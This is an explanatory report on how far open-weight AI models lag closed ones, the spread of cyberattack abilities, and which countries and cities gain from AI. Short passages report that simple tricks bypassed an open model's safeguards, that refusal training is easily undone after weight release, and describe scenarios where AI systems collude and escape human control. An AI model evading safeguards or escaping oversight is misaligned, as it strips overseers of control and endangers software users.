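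The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, though, so a customer who didn't need the weights waited only 52 days after Fable 5.1.

Estimates of the gap also depend on which models are compared. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. TIME, reporting an earlier Epoch study, said the same model took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Much of the difference arises because Raschka counted from the day a closed model first reached Llama's level, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, while the Epoch figure counts from the release of GPT-4, a much older model.

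Estimates of how far a model lags can depend on the test used. SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, matched DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus and put the lag at 9.8 months. Two indexes from the same company can also disagree. Kimi K3.1 Pro tied with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index Raschka used, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 to Fable's 53 on the company's main index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on that index.

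RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" when all or most models have effectively solved it, so that it no longer distinguishes between them. On such a benchmark, the lag between leading developers and others appears to be zero, even if their models still differ on other tasks.

Scores are also uncertain, and researchers have to decide what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this generous standard, open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average lag was six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher best estimate.

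Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. And leading developers don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

### The lag since 2024

Raschka's figures for major releases show no steady trend.

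| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Other estimates differ on whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, but in early 2026 it found a slightly longer average. Good open-weight models have probably arrived two to six months after their closed equivalents in most cases, though some took longer around the end of 2024.

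Extrapolating from a short run of good releases is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin plotted the gap and forecast that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch had found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

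AISI has the clearest evidence that a gap has narrowed, because it has tested models' cyber skills itself since 2023. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by July 2026. On short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months before, but on a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

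### When dangerous abilities spread

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack programs without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

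Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers have also found cause for concern. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can use the code to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

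A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban an attacker or withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently when it releases the weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives less protection after release, because anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reading of code, so a model that improves at these will probably improve at hacking too. A user could also train the downloaded model on the missing material.

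AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that open-weight models have continued to improve at cyberattacks since GLM-5.3. In three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI concluded that open-weight models still lagged behind closed ones by broadly the same amount, but that freely available models had become considerably better at carrying out attacks.

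### Openness or delay

The case for openness rests partly on the benefits AISI lists and partly on cyber defence. A hospital can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software without showing the code to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Small suppliers can build products without fearing that a leading developer will cut them off. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. One AISI network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

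The low price also helps attackers. The case for delay is that it gives defenders more time to find and repair weaknesses before an ability becomes freely available. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. That was probably premature, since CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity. The restriction gave defenders a few more months, until GLM-5.3 came out.

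Delaying access to a model helps only if defenders use the extra time. Finding 10,000 flaws protects nobody until developers write the fixes and users install them, and the Firefox attacks show how exposed users are until then. Waiting also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it harmlessly, so the case for delay is strongest for a few abilities, such as building cyberattacks, and weak for translation or accounting.

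A developer can sell access to a model first and release the weights later, once outsiders have tested it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began selling access. AISI published its test results about a month after the weights came out.

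## Which countries gain

A country without a leading developer can rent the newest model on the day it goes on sale, or wait a few months and download one nearly as good. The countries that invent AI may therefore not gain the most from it. Political scientists have two accounts of how technology makes a country powerful, and each implies that different countries will gain the most.

### Inventing first or using widely

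The older account holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few fast-growing industries and selling things that nobody else can make. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarised this strategy as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If the account applies to AI, the country that trains the best models would gain the most.

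Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. Such a technology, like electricity, is useful in most sectors and leads to further inventions in each. The country need not have invented the technology, but it does need what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply it. Mechanics' institutes did this with evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities later did it for computers by creating computer science degrees.

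The rivalry between Japan and the United States shows how the two accounts differ. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, so on the older account Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, while Japanese service industries changed much less, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding credits American education and training, which produced both a few outstanding technologists and many people who could use computers.

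Ding concludes that the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him, he argued in a 2023 paper that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume. Experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), however, expected American companies to make the breakthroughs but thought China might do better at building AI into its everyday work and its weapons.

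### Objections to Ding's theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of Ding's book, which raise several objections, and his reply. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, because it had far fewer people. He also blames Japan's slow growth after 1990 on a failure to reform its economy. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

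Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also consumes much of what it produces. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level. China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, and its output per person is roughly 16% of the American level, so on Ding's measure China is further behind than Japan was. But his reply doesn't address Kang's point about reform. Share and property prices in Japan also collapsed in the early 1990s, so it is unclear from this case how much of the gap was due to computers.

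Drezner objects that the theory is easier to apply in hindsight. Governments can't easily tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and the benefits may arrive decades after the politicians who funded the technologies have left office. Ding points to research that identifies such technologies early by counting how many different kinds of patent mention them. Early identification is less of a problem for AI, which already has uses in most sectors, but the objection about delayed benefits is harder to answer.

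Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find Ding's idea of skill infrastructure vague. If we recognise good training only because the technology later spread, his theory risks being circular. They also ask whether replacing workers with AI might itself help AI spread. An AI agent that can connect a company's databases supplies some of the engineering skill that Ding says countries must teach, which would help countries with few engineers.

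Dependence on foreign platforms is the most important issue for which countries gain. A company that rents a foreign AI model can lose access overnight, whereas a factory owner who bought a British steam engine kept it, whatever Britain's government later decided.

### Why productive use takes years

The first factories to install electric motors often gained little. As the economic historian Paul David described in 1990, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory as it was, with belts and shafts carrying power to every machine. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new job descriptions and managers who had learned to plan differently. Economists call such spending complementary investment, and the adoption lag is largely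 the time this investment takes.

A parcel company with 100 employees, each handling 1,000 parcels a month, shows how this produces the productivity J-curve. In the first year, ten employees stop handling parcels to correct address records and redesign routes for an AI planner. In the second year, five are still doing this, and the planner raises output by 20% on the half of the work it covers. By the third year, the planner covers all the work.

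| Year | Employees handling parcels | Parcels a month | Parcels per employee (all 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| First | 90 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Second | 95 | 104,500 | 1,045 |
| Third | 100 | 120,000 | 1,200 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the company is building something valuable. Official statistics count the ten employees' hours as work but mostly don't count clean records and better routes as output. If many companies do this at once, a country that is adopting AI well can seem for a while to gain nothing from it. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American boom began several years later.

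AI may spread faster than electric motors did, since most offices already have computers and an internet connection. But an AI agent can't give a hospital legal permission to change how it treats patients, or persuade two departments to share their records. Countries will probably differ more in how quickly they make these legal and organizational changes than in how quickly they get the models.

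### A smaller gain on more tasks

Suppose country A has the best AI model, which raises output by 20% on the tasks where people use it, but they use it for only 15% of the country's work. Country B has an older model that raises output by only 15%, and its people use it for 40% of their work. If we weight each gain by the share of work it affects, the totals are

country A: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

country B: 0.15 × 0.40 = 6%

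Country B gains twice as much with the worse model. This simple sum slightly overstates both gains, because faster work on some tasks leaves the others as slow as before. If s is the share of working time that AI affects and g is the gain on those tasks, and the country needs all tasks in the same proportions as before, its total output grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/(1 + g))

This gives 2.6% for A and 5.5% for B, so the ranking doesn't change. To catch up with B without using AI more widely, A would need a model that raised output on its 15% of tasks by about 53%. Even a model that did those tasks instantly would raise A's total output by only 18%.

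A can still gain more than B if its model is much better. If the model tripled output on its tasks, A would gain 11%, twice as much as B. Which of the two accounts is right therefore depends partly on how large the leader's advantage is and how long it lasts. For most ordinary work, the few months rivals take to copy a model are short compared with the years a company needs to reorganise, which favours Ding's account. His account is weaker for cyberattack and military planning, where a side that is a few months ahead may be able to do lasting damage.

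### Eight futures from RAND

AGI could change the balance of power between countries, which average gains in output don't measure. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) explored this possibility in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, including former policymakers.

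The eight scenarios combine two possibilities for the race to AGI (several developers are close, or one leads) with four possibilities for what happens to the power of the United States and its rivals.

| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: America and its allies adopt AGI fastest and limit rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: the US government controls AGI, and rivals are over a year behind |
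| Its rivals gain | *Cold War 2*: America and China have roughly equal AGI, and America loses its clear military and economic edge | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits China's political system, and China sells surveillance and infrastructure abroad |
| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all obtain it | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems cooperate with one another and escape human control |
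| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and takes steps that risk war |

When there are several developers, a country's position depends largely on how it uses AGI and who its allies are. In the first scenario, America wins because its companies, universities and government departments adopt AGI quickly, and because allies such as Japan help it restrict chips. In *Cold War 2*, AGI remains so expensive that only America and China can afford to develop it, and each tries to tie other countries to its own version. In *The Wild Frontier*, AGI becomes so cheap that no government can control who has it.

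With one leader, which countries gain depends on who leads and whether that leader can keep others out and stay in control. In *The New '90s*, the American government can decide which countries get access and on what terms. But the gains from leading are so large that a rival has a reason to act before it is too late. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in the last scenario with Japan's before it attacked Pearl Harbor, but note that China has nuclear weapons and close trade ties, which might restrain it.

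Both columns contain every kind of outcome, so the number of developers doesn't by itself determine which country gains. The columns also overlap, since *The AGI Coup* appears under a single leader but involves several companies racing one another. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes affect each other. For example, cheaper training adds developers and makes it harder for America to dominate.

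RAND calls a scenario "decentralised" if several organisations develop AGI. In the ecosystem path, by contrast, general capability comes from many services with different owners. If one American company trained the only AGI, RAND would call that centralised, even if 10,000 firms around the world built services on it. Three companies that each built a complete AGI and sold everything themselves would count as decentralised, though hardly any other firm would take part. The scenarios are therefore better evidence about races between developers than about trade in AI services.

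Pavel and colleagues chose the eight scenarios for the size of their effects, not as forecasts of what is likely, and they warn that interviewing mostly AI experts may have led them to overlook other influences. The second axis measures success only for America and its rivals, so Brazil or Kenya could do well or badly in any of the scenarios.

The first scenario assumes that being ahead in AI brings a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is uncertain, because a "fast follower" might get most of the benefits, at least if it has enough compute. Ding makes a similar argument.

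### From having AGI to using it

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the American think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others. The country would first have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength or influence, and AGI would have to do useful jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. If AGI could run a port for $30 million a year, but staff with ordinary software could do it just as well for $20 million, the port would gain nothing by switching.

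CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between America and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information people see around the world
- new military abilities
- AI systems that escape human control or pursue the wrong goals
- political effects at home, such as unrest after people lose their jobs

The last two could weaken the country that gets AGI first. For example, a government might gain a stronger army but lose much of the benefit through a political crisis.

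The report also sets out the choices facing both governments in four phases: while both pursue AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it, and when both have it. It adds that these phases may blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. That would be especially likely with a patchwork AGI, which might have no clear arrival date. A government could hardly decide how to respond to a rival's AGI if its own experts disagreed about whether the rival had one.

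CNAS advises America to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. This advice makes sense only if the second country has a reasonable chance of catching up. The second country might have no chance if AI sped up its own improvement enough for the leader to keep pulling away.

### Which countries use AI now

Microsoft publishes the most frequent international estimates of AI use. It adjusts anonymous records from its own products for differences in devices, software and internet access to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period.

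| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first column draws partly on the Microsoft (2026) report for that quarter. The rest comes from two news reports on the next edition, RYT9 (2026) in Thai and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) in Chinese. The Chinese report puts the Emirates at 70.1% in the second quarter, unchanged from the first. The Thai report's figure fits better with *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), which reports that the Emirates' lead over Singapore grew.

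The United States has most of the leading AI developers but ranks 21st in AI use. Neither the Emirates nor Singapore has a leading developer. This supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it, but it doesn't show that the Emirates gains more from AI, because the figures count light and heavy users alike.

The estimates are also less certain for some countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Many people in poorer countries use only a phone, so estimates for those countries rely more on Microsoft's adjustments than on its direct records from computers.

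*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure of AI use cited here, found that richer countries tend to use AI much more. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the Global North (mostly rich countries), compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The gap was 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025.

AI use grew by almost the same proportion in the North and the South in the second half of 2025, by 7.9% and 7.6%. Microsoft (2026) reported that it grew nearly twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but the North started from a higher level. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely a year later, so poorer countries are falling only slightly further behind in relative terms.

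The averages cover countries that differ widely. IT-Online reports that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than in Japan. South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies.

### Whether open-weight models help smaller and poorer countries

Open-weight models can make AI much cheaper. At average OpenRouter prices in April 2026, a teacher who used two million tokens a month would have paid about $15.60 for Anthropic's models or about 60 cents for DeepSeek's. If she earned $200 a month, switching to DeepSeek would have cut the cost from nearly 8% of her income to 0.3%.

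Open-weight models also let small countries build on work they could not afford to repeat. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen as the base for a 2025 model designed for Southeast Asian languages. A commercial developer might see little profit in Khmer or Lao, but a national programme can build on an existing model and pay only for the extra training.

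Language seems to matter for adoption. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's rapid growth in early 2026 to models that handled Asian languages better, with the largest changes in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Both open and closed models improved, so this growth doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and runs on the company's own computers, so its users may have chosen it for the price rather than because anyone can download the model's weights.

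The broader figures show no large effect so far. Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled between December 2025 and November 2026, yet the ratio between North and South barely changed in the first half of 2026. Many of those tokens came from programmers' agents, which would hardly show up in Microsoft's count of individual users. It seems clear that open-weight models have lowered the cost of building AI services, but nobody has yet shown that they bring many more people in poorer countries into productive use of AI.

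Poorer countries face obstacles to using AI besides price. A clinic without reliable electricity gains little from a cheaper model, and a farmer who can't read needs a voice service in her language that works over a poor phone connection. Local firms may be best placed to build such services, and this is where a variety of suppliers could help these countries most.

### What stays concentrated

Suppose a Kenyan firm sells clinics a service that summarises patient records. The firm owns the service, but it runs on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a data centre owned by an American cloud company. The data centre uses Nvidia chips, which a company in Taiwan made with machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing equipment. The governments of China, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore each have some power over what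 the service runs on.

No government can recall Kimi's weights from a firm that has its own copy, but the American government can influence where the firm runs them and how good the next version will be. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

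*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Slower releases would affect Kenya too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released its weights. If nobody else released a strong open-weight model, that lag would grow to about eight months before the next Kimi release on a six-month schedule, or about 14 months on a yearly one. Other open-weight developers would shorten the wait, but most of the strong ones are also Chinese and may face the same limits.

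Governments can also restrict closed models directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described its framework for early government access to new models as voluntary, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

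For a business that relied on the withdrawn models, 19 days is a long time. One that had tested an alternative in advance could have switched within hours, with somewhat worse results. But having several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to if they all answer to the same government. A firm that replaces Claude with GPT still depends on the United States.

Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States doesn't own the whole chip supply chain, so its control depends on cooperation from allies such as Japan and South Korea. Strict controls may also encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips, which would eventually give other countries a second source.

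### The United States

The United States will probably gain most from selling AI. Nvidia, the five largest infrastructure companies and the three developers that most prominent agents rely on are all American. They earn money even when a firm in another country owns the service built on their products.

America is less impressive as a user of AI, since 20 countries had higher shares of users in mid-2026. Ding thinks its universities and large supply of software engineers give it a good chance of spreading AI into productive work, but that its government has put too much effort into stopping inventions from leaking to China. He says that turning away Chinese students, for example, would reduce the number of AI engineers in America.

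Restrictions on access also have a commercial cost. Every sudden withdrawal of access gives foreign customers a reason to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, and customers who can switch easily won't pay as much for closed models. The United States would gain from its lead under either account of national power, but controls that protect the lead could reduce the income from it.

### China

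China's official strategy resembles Ding's advice more closely than America's does. In August 2025 its government, the State Council, published plans for an "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide China's AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley.

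Targets like these can mislead. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks whose measures define successful adoption. A factory manager could help meet a 70% target by installing an agent that nobody uses. Microsoft's estimates for China are too uncertain to provide a good independent check, so we can't yet tell whether AI Plus has overcome the weakness Ding described.

China can gain a great deal without the best model if its factories and offices use good ones widely. Chip controls are still a problem in that case, because running AI across a whole economy takes a lot of compute, as training does. China's prospects therefore depend more on getting enough chips and honestly measuring how firms use them than on reaching AGI first.

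### Middle powers

Europe shows that a region can lag in developing AI while many of its people use it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Yet by mid-2026 nearly half of working-age people in France, Ireland and Norway used AI, a much higher share than in the United States. The paper also found low rates of AI use in European industry, however, so Europeans may be using chatbots a lot without having reorganised much of their work.

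The EU is trying to build more capacity. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports plans for seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, costing about €30 billion. That is little more than 1% of what the five American companies have committed, though their total covers many more years and purposes. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026) describes a blueprint in which the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposes that Europe should have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. If world capacity grew fourfold by then, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold to raise its share from 5% to 15%.

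Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline. I think that choice is too stark for ordinary commercial use, because a European company can rent American models and keep a Chinese or European open-weight model as a backup. The strongest case for European data centres is as insurance against a foreign government cutting off access. A country needs enough computing power under its own laws to keep hospitals, banks and public offices running if that happens, which is far less than it would need to match the frontier.

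The Emirates, Singapore and South Korea have shown that middle powers can adopt AI quickly. They have the money, engineers and internet connections to benefit from competition between foreign suppliers, so they probably gain more than any other group from a market with many suppliers. Their main weakness is that America and China could each press them to stop using the other's technology, as happens in RAND's *Cold War 2*.

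### Poorer countries

Poorer countries have the most to gain from cheap expertise, because they have fewer doctors, lawyers and engineers per person. A good medical service that costs a few cents may be worth more to a village two hours from the nearest doctor than to a city with ten hospitals. Where poorer countries have no old computer systems to replace, they can also avoid some of the cost of adopting AI.

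But these are also the countries with the least money for complementary investment. If AI raises output by 15% on the tasks where people use it, but they use it for only 5% of their work, total output grows by less than 1%. Some countries could also lose income as AI takes over call-centre and clerical work that rich countries now pay them to do. And most of what their firms spend on models and computing will go abroad.

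Cheaper open-weight models improve poorer countries' prospects, but spending on electricity, phone networks and training would probably help them more at present than a national AI model. Without that spending, a poorer country could have access to nearly the same models as a rich one and still get only a small part of the benefit.

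## Which cities and regions gain

AI use is uneven within countries, even though people have access to the same models. In September 2025, use of Anthropic's Claude in Washington, D.C. was 3.82 times what the city's population would predict, while in Mississippi it was only 0.21 times, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Washington is a city full of office workers and Mississippi is a whole state. The companies that build AI are also unevenly spread, for reasons economists have studied since the 1890s.

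### Why firms settle near one another

Firms and workers tend to gain from being near one another, an effect called agglomeration. The gains come from shared suppliers, a deep labour market and knowledge that passes between neighbours. Each of these would change if advanced AI came from many services instead of one developer's system.

Many small AI firms in one city can together support patent lawyers, testers and investors that a single small firm couldn't keep in business, while a leading developer can employ its own lawyers and testers. AI firms now buy much of what they need online, including compute, models and some legal drafting, but investment has stayed local. *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by the property company CBRE, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has attracted 80% of American venture funding for AI since 2020.

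Small firms also depend more than large ones on the local labour market. Suppose a city has 20 firms, and each needs 5 engineers in a bad year and 15 in a good one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and each firm's are independent of the others'. A single firm's needs vary by 50% around an average of 10. Together the firms need 200 engineers on average, with a typical variation of 5 × √20, or about 22, which is 11%. An engineer who loses one job in the city can therefore usually find another there. A single company that employed all 200 could move them between projects, so it would depend less on its neighbours. If AI agents took over most of the engineering, this advantage of a cluster would shrink.

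Knowledge passes between firms when engineers talk over lunch or change employers. A large developer has many experts in its own building, whereas a ten-person firm has to learn more from outsiders. But the most useful outsiders may not work in AI. The Porto freight firm from earlier sections probably learns more from customs brokers than it would from programmers in San Francisco.

Selling services online doesn't necessarily spread out the jobs of producing them. Much of the film industry could stay in Los Angeles partly because people everywhere can watch the films made there. AI services might similarly have customers everywhere and most of their suppliers in a few cities.

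### What Brookings measured

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, has mapped American AI activity several times since 2021. Its report *The geography of AI* used seven measures of activity such as patents, research papers, start-ups and job advertisements. It found that the Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas had over half of the country's AI activity. In *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy*, Muro and Liu (2021) estimated that the same places had 40–50% of AI research and 50–60% of AI firms and hiring.

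After ChatGPT's release, Brookings looked separately at jobs in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) found that six metropolitan areas had 47% of the job advertisements. A few months later, Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* reported that ten areas had over 60%, with nearly a quarter in the Bay Area.

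Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) widened the study to 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption, and sorted 195 metropolitan areas into six groups. San Francisco and San Jose were "superstars", and 28 others were "star hubs". These 30 areas had two-thirds of all AI-related job advertisements, and the Bay Area alone had 13%. This share is not directly comparable with the Bay Area's figure of nearly a quarter in 2023, which counted only generative AI. Brookings found that AI activity had spread only modestly beyond the main centres.

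Houston is an example of a star hub. InnovationMap's *Houston named 'star' metro for artificial intelligence in new report* lists 210 AI start-ups founded or recorded there over ten years, and 11,369 advertisements in 2024 for jobs requiring AI skills. Most of the employers who placed those advertisements were probably not AI companies.

### Workers spread faster than companies

The table shows the newest figures for workers with AI skills, from June 2026, alongside the previous year's. The 2026 figures come from CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), and the earlier ones come from RENTV's *Seattle-Area Ranks Second Among Top Tech Talent Market Amid Adoption of AI* (2025).

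| Area | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 76,079 | 98,699 | 30% |
| New York | 47,245 | 67,949 | 44% |
| Seattle | 32,965 | 41,591 | 26% |
| United States and Canada | about 518,000 | 751,000 | 45% |

The three leading areas' combined share fell from about 30% to 28%. Atlanta, Philadelphia, Dallas, Washington and Chicago all grew by at least 45%. The data come from LinkedIn, so some of this growth may be programmers who learned to use AI and updated their profiles.

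AI companies remain more concentrated than AI workers. Since 2019 they have leased nearly 11 million square feet of office space in San Francisco, compared with 4.0 million in Manhattan and 3.7 million in Boston. Most of the largest AI start-ups are also in the Bay Area. Together with the venture funding, these figures suggest that both model developers and firms that build on other companies' models still favour the region, although the figures do not separate the two groups.

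Job listings give little sign that the Bay Area is becoming less specialised in AI. CBRE reports that AI's share of American tech job listings rose from 11% in 2022 to 31% in June 2026. In the Bay Area the share rose from 20% to 57%, about 1.8 times the national figure in both years.

Canada's AI workers are also concentrated in its largest cities. Toronto has 33,419, almost as many as Washington, and Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver together have 60% of the country's total. The top four American areas have only 37% of the US total, though any skilled industry would probably be more concentrated in a country with fewer large cities.

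AI jobs are more clustered than nursing or pharmacy jobs, and the number of openings alone doesn't explain the difference. *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread* (2026), a count by the job-search company MobiusEngine, found that 16 cities had half of the open AI roles in America on 29 October. It took 277 cities to reach half for registered nurses, and 251 for pharmacy, which had fewer openings than AI. The count leaves out about a third of advertisements because they don't name a city.

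### Data centres bring few jobs

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation*, Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, says that where companies build data centres depends on customers' need to be close, electricity, internet connections, land and sometimes water. Labour hardly affects the choice. Financial firms still want computers nearby because they need fast connections, but many other customers now trust a distant cloud provider.

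Greenstein sees little evidence that data centres attract other industries in the way that railway hubs often did. The only American place where data centres themselves clearly cluster is Ashburn, Virginia, where major internet lines met in the 1990s.

Data centres might spread more widely if advanced AI comes from many suppliers. Greenstein notes that some engineers want all the chips for one very large model in a single building. If customers get more value from many specialised models, developers don't need to put all the chips in one place.

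*New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings paper by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares about 1,500 American facilities with 52 projects that companies announced but then cancelled. It uses this comparison because counties that attracted data centres were already growing faster than others. In the decade after its first large centre opened, a typical county gained roughly 100–200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2–5%.

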